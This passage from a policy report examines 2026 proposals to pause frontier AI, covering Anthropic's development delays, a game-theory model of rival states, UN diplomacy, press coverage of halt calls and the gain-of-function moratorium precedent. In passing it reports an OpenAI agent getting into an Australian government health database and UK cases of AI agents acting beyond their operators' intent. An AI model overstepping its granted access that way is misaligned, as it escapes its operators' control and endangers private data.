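Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, sharply criticized the shorter wait and wrote that he should have said 85 rather than 50.

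Häggström supposes that dangerous self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude models. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits, since older models would still be available. By Amodei's reasoning, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily is much too short.

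Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors will punish a company for a short delay. They might react differently to a delay long enough for a competitor to take Anthropic's customers.

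Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced comparable delays, even though Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slower pace in September. The companies have not agreed on a shared schedule, and each company that has announced a delay can reverse it at any time. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security progress is unsatisfactory in January, but Anthropic will assess that progress itself.

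## Other governments and the condition that rivals stop too

An American law could meet part of the condition that AI companies attach to stopping. It would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI at once, so none of them would have to trust the others. But it would not bind Chinese developers, which is why Hassabis wanted every country as well as every company to join a pause. That would require at least the Chinese government's consent and a way for each side to check that the other had stopped.

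The usual objection to a moratorium is that each country gains by carrying on. As an example, Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to Eddie Wu, the Alibaba chief executive who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues accept that states follow their own interests, but use game theory to argue that those interests may favor a joint moratorium.

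### A model of two rival states

Roussel and colleagues model two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, which could be the United States and China. Each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI it built, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. They chose the 15 percent figure after looking at surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

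The calculation has five steps:

1. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Δ is the size of its lead, and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. With no lead, each state has a 50 percent chance.
2. If only one state races, it multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).
3. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything.
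4. A catastrophe costs both states C, whichever of them caused it. C can be greater than 1, because extinction could be much worse than winning is good.
5. Each state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is the state's own chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins, and r is its rival's. Each is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

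Racing improves a state's chance of winning the prize but makes catastrophe more likely. The expected loss from that added risk grows in proportion to C, the harm a catastrophe would do to the state, while the value of the better chance does not depend on C. If C is high enough, even a completely selfish state does better by pausing.

Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Racing alone multiplies a state's odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If C is 4, racing against a paused rival is worth

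0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4) ≈ 0.20.

Pausing as well would be worth 0.50, an even chance of a safe win. The same formula gives the other payoffs:

| Outcome for one state | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| Best choice | Race, whatever the rival does | Do the same as the rival | Pause, whatever the rival does |

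When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. Once C reaches about 1.6, each wants to pause if the other does, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". Once it reaches about 8.9, each would pause even if its rival kept racing. That would not be a high value for a leader who thought a catastrophe would kill everyone.

The thresholds are lower if losing is less disastrous. With W at 0.7, they fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

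The thresholds also differ between the two states if one is ahead. A frontrunner with a 73 percent chance of winning an equal contest would join a joint pause once C reached 0.4, but the laggard would hold out until 2.8. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "We're leading now over China by a lot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He meant this as a reason to carry on, but in the model a large lead means the leader gives up less by pausing, and the laggard needs more persuading.

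### Whether the assumptions hold

In the model, both governments hold the same beliefs about the danger. If one instead acted as though C were 1 and the other as though it were 4, the first, being less worried, would decide the outcome. It would race whatever the second did, and the second would then race too.

The probability of catastrophe matters as much as its size. ABC News has reported that Trump calls fears about AI a "hoax". Suppose he put the risk at 1 percent instead of 15, and racing still gave the same advantage in speed. C would then have to reach about 38 before a joint pause was in his interest. (Roussel and colleagues use 15 percent for both the danger and the speed gained, so this calculation has to separate them.)

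They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing President Biden's executive order and the national institutes that test AI for safety. Both are weak evidence that a moratorium is getting closer. Trump revoked the order, and governments set up the institutes to evaluate new models, which doesn't require stopping anyone from building them.

Verification matters most in the "Trust" range, where the payoffs determine how confident each state would need to be that the other will pause. If C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause too. If C is 4, 31 percent is enough. Two frightened governments could therefore reach an agreement with much less reliable inspections than two mildly worried ones would need.

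Inspections are a political problem as well as a technical one. Satellites can spot a large data center, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. To prove that it had stopped, a government would have to let foreigners inspect buildings, or at least computer records, that might contain commercial and military secrets. If it refused, its rival could not tell whether the government was cheating or just protecting those secrets.

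A third developer could also undermine a pause between two states. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a moratorium rational in a narrower range of conditions. Their model ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence, although in reality the loser might later build its own with fewer precautions.

Finally, this model assumes that a pausing state keeps working toward superintelligence slowly and safely, so somebody always wins, even when both states pause. Because it has no payoff for nobody winning, which would be the result of a ban, it is a better guide to a slowdown or a conditional moratorium than to a ban.

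### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The UN Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, when China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. France convened the September 2026 meeting, the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how events outside the meeting had made it more urgent. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

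Amodei made three requests, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments;
- common standards for testing models, with notification of incidents that affect global security.

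The second would provide many of the mechanisms needed for a joint pause, but Altman did not ask the Council to arrange one. He also asked for common standards, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats.

Altman went further, saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. If governments enforced that rule, it would be a conditional moratorium, possibly a long one. He did not say who would judge the evidence. Both men told the Council that their companies would slow down when safety required it, though ABC News noted that both companies had released new models since the men called for pacing earlier that month.

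Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). He also opposed any new structure for global governance. American opposition is especially important because the United States can veto a binding Council resolution, as can the other four permanent members, China, Russia, Britain and France.

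### Britain and France

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the company heads were right to say the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He wanted a single set of global standards and promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", an agreement on four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Under the compact, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the technology should serve the public good. Burnham warned that recursive self-improvement was bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point", but he did not ask anyone to stop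 working on it.

The first guardrail, taken literally, could require a halt. The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that insisted on being able to step in would have to block more powerful systems until someone produced that proof. The plan does not specify what should happen to a developer who can't meet the guardrail.

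Britain also has ambitions that a halt would frustrate. In September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that Britain should be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In the same statement, he reported several cases in which AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended.

France takes a similar position. At the Council, Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared AI to atomic energy, which countries had to regulate to gain the benefits and "avoid the worst". France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, so the comparison suggests inspections and limits on dangerous uses more than an end to development.

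### China's stated position

China's official statements support governing AI through the United Nations, and none of those described here asks developers to stop. At a high-level Security Council meeting in 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that countries urgently needed a consensus on governance to ensure that AI was "for good and for all", and cited President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*). A day later, in September 2025, he praised the UN's new dialogue on AI and its scientific panel as "a significant step forward" (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

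Xi's initiative, which China published in 2023, calls for keeping AI under human control and opposes attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development. China might see a halt that froze the current American lead as such an obstruction, so it would probably want something in return, such as access to advanced chips.

China Daily (2026) reported that on 31 July 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, listed openness and open-source cooperation among the principles that would guide its work on AI governance. Both are hard to combine with a halt, because people who have downloaded a model can keep developing it. In November he told the Security Council that AI could help maintain peace or escalate conflicts, and that humanity should use and govern it responsibly (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian,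 has called the military use of AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

These texts show what China wants other countries to hear, and its leaders may be more worried or less worried than they say in public. Supporting global governance has also required little of China so far. As long as the United States rejects the idea, nobody will ask China to admit inspectors.

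### Diplomacy from September to November 2026

Governments and UN officials produced several texts and promises in the autumn of 2026, none of which is known to commit anyone to stop.

| Date | Event | What it contains | Commitment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | AI must stay under human control | None reported |
| September | US-China summit | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | None |
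| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | None |
| November | Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen | Talk of "joint guardrails" | None announced |
| 23 November | António Guterres's call | A global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | None |

The incident channel is the most practical result between the two countries that matter most. Each could use it to warn the other about an escaped AI system, which might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it doesn't let either side inspect the other's data centers. The White House described the dialogue as being about "super intelligence", its term for all AI.

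Trump said he and Xi had agreed on guardrails in Shenzhen, but he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would extend that promise to other weapons, but both governments could keep it while racing to build superintelligence.

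Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call. According to The Next Web, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that signed could therefore comply fully without delaying its next model.

In September, Guterres used his farewell address to world leaders to call for "responsible pacing", as Aguirre noted. That came closer to asking for a slowdown than his November call, reported by Al Jazeera, which is about managing risks. As secretary-general he can't bind any country, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for nearly all of the year he allowed.

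Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. With less than four weeks left, no such agreement seems close.

### Whether any government has backed a halt

No national government appears to have endorsed a halt to superintelligence, and no parliament appears to have voted for one. Support within governments comes from individual legislators, such as Sobel in Britain and Sanders and Casar in the United States. In December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians backed a ControlAI campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems, according to The Guardian. A member could support such rules without wanting development to stop.

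Aguirre has proposed measures that countries could take without waiting for the United States and China to agree. In September he urged all countries to halt recursive self-improvement, require licenses before companies develop or release AI, and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Most countries have no frontier developers, so market exclusion would be their main source of pressure. The European Union, for example, could bar models from a company that let AI build its own successors. European businesses would then lose access to some of the best models, and the company would change course only if it valued those customers more than its position relative to competitors.

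## Press coverage of calls to halt AI

Politicians can judge the risk of supporting a halt partly from how journalists write about one. If reporters routinely present a ban on superintelligence as one policy option among several, a senator can back it with less fear of ridicule, so coverage is some evidence of where the Overton window lies. It is much weaker evidence of public support, because editors also run stories they find alarming or absurd, and a proposal can get a lot of attention from critics who say it would never work.

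### Volume, prominence, framing and sources

The volume of coverage is the number of articles. Prominence is how likely readers are to notice them, which depends on placement and length as well as number, so a count of articles alone doesn't measure it. After AI scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, CNN (2023) complained in its media newsletter that news organizations had treated it as "just another headline."

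An article can frame a call to halt AI in more than one way, for example as both a serious proposal and a fringe view or company tactic. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) presents the call as a serious proposal, but the analyst Rob Enderle told the site that a pause was "practically impossible" and that Anthropic was mostly marketing itself. Anyone coding the article should therefore record the framing of the headline and the body separately.

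Readers of this coverage should distinguish a fringe view from a mistaken one. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* emphasized critics of the 2023 letter but granted that it made some valid points. Journalists rarely do that for an idea they consider absurd.

Neither Scientific American's June 2026 article nor SiliconANGLE's quoted a supporter of a halt from outside Anthropic, a company with an obvious financial interest, although some scientists and campaigners had wanted a halt for years. Scientific American did quote two skeptics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who mocked the industry's "hype train".

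### How to count articles

Researchers often study news coverage with GDELT, which logs online news from around the world, and Media Cloud, which keeps lists of news outlets by country. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used both in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT for 41 AI-related keywords and found 1,218,058 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They then used Media Cloud's list of national outlets to remove company and technical blogs, which left 235,636 articles. Of these, they kept the 163,314 from outlets with a usable political bias rating, but could download only 42,853 because of paywalls, sign-up pages and missing content. The final sample probably underrepresents newspapers that charge for access, including many that politicians read.

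A study of calls to halt AI would need narrower search terms, such as "AI" or "superintelligence" together with "pause", "moratorium", "halt", "ban" or "slow down". Each would also return irrelevant articles. For example, a search for "AI" and "ban" in coverage from spring 2023 would find many stories about data protection, because Italy's privacy regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT nine days after the Future of Life Institute's letter.

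Researchers also have to remove articles about the 2025 freeze on state AI laws. Excluding every article that mentions state laws would lose some that discuss a halt, so they should read the doubtful ones. Articles about data center moratoria need their own category. In articles published since September 2026, researchers have to check whether the writer uses "super intelligence" in the White House's broader sense.

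In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis newspaper database for "existential risk" AND AI OR "artificial intelligence". Nexis processes OR before AND, so the search worked as she intended. A database that processes AND first would have returned every article containing "artificial intelligence", whether or not it mentioned existential risk.

Researchers then have to allow for the growth of AI news in general. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch, and concludes that almost any topic related to AI would have taken up more space afterwards. The usual correction is to divide:

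share = articles about a halt / all articles about AI.

Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in one month, 50 of them about a halt, and 4,000 in a later month, 100 of them about a halt. The number of articles about a halt has doubled, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 5 to 2.5 percent. The number is a better guide to how often readers come across the idea, while the share is a better guide to how much journalists care about it compared with other AI news.

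Next, at least two people should independently code a random sample by hand, using written definitions. They can measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Allaham and colleagues reached 0.97 on 1,060 summaries of AI's negative effects. They then had GPT-4o label the rest, but it did much worse, averaging 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed items and false matches. They therefore analyzed only the six categories, including existential risk, in which GPT-4o had found at least 70 percent of what the human coders found.

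The coded sample can also correct the original count. If 1,000 articles match the search and 120 of a random 200 are about a halt, the best estimate is 600 relevant articles, give or take about 70. Estimating how many relevant articles the search missed would also require reading a sample of AI articles that did not match.

Software is a poor substitute for coding articles on this subject by hand. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) compared the two methods on coverage of AI and found that the automated analysis identified topics fairly reliably but missed people's individual positions. It also overestimated the role of politicians, because articles often name people who don't speak in them. A program could easily count President Trump as a participant in every story about a slowdown without recording that he opposes it.

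### What published studies have found

No published content analysis appears to focus on coverage of the 2023 letter, though several cover the months around it. Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk appeared in 7.24 percent of the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, while about half covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception. The existential-risk articles, about 1,180 in total, made up 2.8 percent of all the AI articles in the sample, so the topic can look marginal or fairly common depending on which percentage is cited.

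Existential risk came up somewhat more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). An article can mention the risk in order to dismiss it, so this difference does not show that right-leaning outlets were more sympathetic to a halt. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that coverage also differed between countries for every type of risk except privacy and security, so results from American newspapers may not hold elsewhere.

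Most press coverage of AI has not been frightening. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". But talk of catastrophe became more common in 2023. That year, for the first time, more newspaper articles about an "apocalypse" touched on AI than on nuclear concerns, according to The Conversation.

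A less obvious problem for supporters of a halt is the belief that nobody can stop AI. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study that found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability" in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. Even an article that is very critical of AI can weaken the case for a halt if it assumes the technology is coming anyway.

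The research closest to the subject is by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They combined newspaper articles and Twitter posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, and identified three main debates about AI, one of which was whether to slow it down or speed it up. Their software groups words that tend to appear in similar contexts, so it can't measure what share of articles favored a slowdown. A Spanish study, *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (2026), identifies types of risk and who raised them, but this also differs from counting demands for a halt.

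*Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, has the only large sample of coverage from 2026. It found that 57 percent of the coverage was positive, according to Marketing-Interactive's *What's behind the disconnect splitting the AI narrative?* But the sample covers AI in general, not calls to halt it in particular, and ends in June, before the staff petition and the company heads' calls for a slowdown.

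| Study | News sample | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nerlich | Over 2,000 articles in English, about 200 of them in British newspapers | 2005 to June 2023 |
| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* | 5,846 articles | Six months either side of November 2022 |
| *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* | 2,705 texts from six Spanish newspapers | December 2022 to November 2023 |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2026 | 371,312 newspaper articles | January 2018 to June 2024 |
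| Allaham and colleagues | 42,853 articles from 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 |
| CARMA | 6,006 articles from 500 outlets | January to June 2026 |

No study seems to have measured 2026 press coverage of calls to halt AI, or coverage of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Claims that the press now takes a halt more seriously therefore rely on individual examples.

### Headlines about Anthropic in June 2026

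Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, supported a mechanism that would give leading developers "the option" to slow or pause together.

Many headlines that day and the next made a stronger claim. SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic "calls for global pause". TechCentral.ie and The Jakarta Post ran the same story from the news agency AFP under the headline "Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development". *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) and The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause as self-improving systems edge closer* (2026) both said in their headlines that the company "urges" a global pause.

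Other outlets were more accurate. The Irish Times (2026) wrote of a "plan to pause", and Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) added "if risks rise". Axios' headline, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), did not mention a pause.

The results of counting these eight headlines depend heavily on the rule:

| What the researcher counts | Result |
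|---|---|
| Headlines containing "pause" | 6 of 8 |
| Headlines containing "pause" or "halt" | 7 of 8 |
| Headlines in which Anthropic calls for or urges a pause | 5 of 8 |
| The same, counting articles with shared text once | 4 of 6 |
| Requests for an immediate pause in Anthropic's post | 0 |

The fourth row treats the two AFP articles as one and also combines The Irish Times and Arab News, whose opening sentences are nearly identical. A simple keyword count would record six reports of support for a pause, but they all covered one event, and the company had asked for something else.

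The articles were usually more accurate than their headlines. AFP wrote that Anthropic had "suggested" a pause and quoted the sentence about having the option. It also quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Quartz (2026) correctly opened with Anthropic's call for a "coordinated mechanism". The headlines had some basis, since Anthropic also thought that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. Semafor was therefore closer to Anthropic's position when it reported a call for a slowdown, though it left out the need for others to join.

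The stronger version of Anthropic's position continued to circulate. On 16 June Tham (2026), in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, wrote that the company had "called for a global pause". A day later Fudan University published a commentary saying that Anthropic had called on the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause their work. Such repetition can make a halt look more widely accepted than it is. It also exposes Anthropic to charges of hypocrisy for continuing its own work, although the company never offered to stop alone.

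Anthis and colleagues warn that messages lose their qualifications as they spread and sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can become "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. As an example, they cite Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of slowing AI, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

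The organizers of the May 2023 extinction statement avoided some of this by keeping it to 22 words. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that a long list of possible policies "dilutes the message", according to Columbia Journalism Review. The statement was hard to misreport because it proposed no policy, but for the same reason its coverage is very weak evidence of whether journalists would accept a halt.

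### Editorials and opinion pieces

Editorials would be better evidence of acceptance than news stories because they state the newspaper's own position. No pair of editorials on a halt from the same newspaper, one from 2023 and one from 2026, seems to be available. Tham's column in The Straits Times argues that effective guardrails will have to come from the United States and China, but it is one writer's opinion.

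The closest comparison is between two Axios news analyses. In September 2023, Axios wrote that the letter's organizers had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that lawmakers, investors and ordinary people faced the "gut-level question" of why to race toward a technology that its own builders fear. It compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

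The later article treats the fear as more mainstream, but it is mostly about the risk of extinction and mentions a ban only briefly. Two articles from one outlet can't show that press attitudes toward a halt have changed overall.

### Whether coverage leads opinion or follows events

Coverage of AI risk mostly seems to follow events and famous people. In the British articles that Nerlich examined, attention came with a new Cambridge research center in 2012, a Hollywood film in 2014 and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023. The articles kept naming the same few people, especially Martin Rees, Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. CARMA found that Anthropic's share of coverage among AI companies rose from 4 percent in 2025 to 17 percent in the first half of 2026. Marketing-Interactive reported that CARMA attributed the rise to the company's public clashes with the US government over military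 AI and export controls.

The wave of extinction stories in September 2026 fits this pattern. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. As Axios pointed out, such estimates were not new. Hinton had given odds of 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. The news was that an insider had quit over the danger and a senior colleague had publicly agreed. Journalists were also partly reporting on public interest that had already spread without press coverage.

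The coverage had little visible effect on the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast, which was about the same in late September as in February. Sanders had released a summary of his proposed ban on superintelligence days before the panic, so the panic cannot explain the proposal.

However, there is experimental evidence that coverage can affect what people worry about. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms. This is evidence against the common objection that warnings about extinction distract the public from problems such as bias and misinformation.

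The experiment measured reactions soon after people read the headlines, and people who become more concerned do not necessarily support a halt. To test for a lasting effect, researchers would need to compare the share of coverage about a halt with answers to the same poll question over several years, but no poll has yet repeated a question about a pause for that long.

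## The moratorium on gain-of-function research

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter listed gain-of-function research among its precedents. Bird flu scientists stopped this work voluntarily in 2012, and the US government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and again in 2025, in each case without needing a new law.

In policy debates, gain-of-function research means work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Taken literally, the term covers much more. A U.S. Government FAQ (2014) applied it to any modification that gives a biological agent "new or enhanced activity", which would include much harmless laboratory work. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, trace the policy term to two bird flu projects and find that no later definition has been widely accepted.

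Researchers can't always predict what an altered pathogen will do, so a rule has to cover what they could reasonably expect as well as what happens. Scientists who want dangerous experiments stopped may disagree about whether a particular project is dangerous, but they would probably agree that few projects are in dispute. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, report that workshop scientists with varied opinions judged the contested work to be a very small fraction of biological research.

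### The researchers' voluntary halt, 2012 to 2013

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote papers on how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

That December the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts worried about misuse, had recommended this. The panel changed its mind in March 2012, although 6 of 18 members still opposed publishing some details of Fouchier's study, and the journals eventually printed both papers in full.

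In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to "a voluntary pause of 60 days" on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review their rules. They later extended the pause. After almost eight months, Fouchier and colleagues argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* that scientists who had their governments' approval should resume the work.

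Forty of the researchers ended the halt on 23 January 2013, about a year after it began. They said that some countries had met the halt's aims and others were close, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). So the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to restart them. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. A *Nature* editorial agreed that this assessment was still missing, but said the year had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the safety precautions.

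Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed the letter ending the halt. Fouchier planned to restart some of his work within weeks with money from outside the NIH. Kawaoka had no other funder, so he had to wait for American agencies to finish their funding guidelines.

### The funding pause of October 2014

In 2014 dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and a separate mishap at a government laboratory involved bird flu. Neither accident came from a gain-of-function experiment, but they suggested that even highly respected laboratories could not be relied on to contain dangerous pathogens.

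On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would immediately stop releasing new money for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The announcement surprised many researchers, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. It covered every federal agency, although only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had funded the projects the NSABB examined. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that including every agency removed any impression that scientists could get the money from another one instead.

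The pause, as officials called it, was a conditional moratorium by this report's definitions, because it would end only when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy, and aimed to finish in under a year, but the process took 38 months.

The government had more power over some projects than others. It ordered contractors to stop, but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily and encouraged researchers without federal money to do the same. Scientists who would soon need another NIH grant had an obvious reason to agree, while privately funded scientists did not.

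The NIH initially wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. The final number of projects was 21, and 10 of them later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. To grant an exemption, the head of the funding agency had to state in writing that the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Some of the early exemptions were for work on animal models of SARS and MERS, which researchers needed to develop treatments and vaccines.

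NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) also record some confusion about what the pause covered. Some scientists feared that it would stop routine monitoring of natural flu viruses, so the NIH sent letters explaining that it was not meant to. An internal board at the CDC decided that none of the agency's own projects fell under the pause, and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch questioned how the board had classified them. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, pointed out that few laboratories had to stop work but the effect on those few was large.

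### The scientific case for and against

Lipsitch became one of the best-known critics of gain-of-function research. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), he and Galvani relied on the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics written after the Second World War. They interpreted it as allowing experiments that endanger life only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough and safer methods can't provide them. They thought experiments with such pathogens failed that test, since even a moderate research program would pose a substantial risk to human life.

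How large that risk is remains the main point of disagreement. Later in 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University estimated that each laboratory doing such work had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic. If a pandemic killed 20 million people, the lower figure would mean an average of

0.0001 × 20 million = 2,000 deaths

per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory should start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate is more than three million times higher than that. They relied largely on past accident rates at other secure laboratories, while Fouchier assumed that his additional precautions would work and would rarely fail together. The accidents of 2014 were a reason to doubt that assumption.

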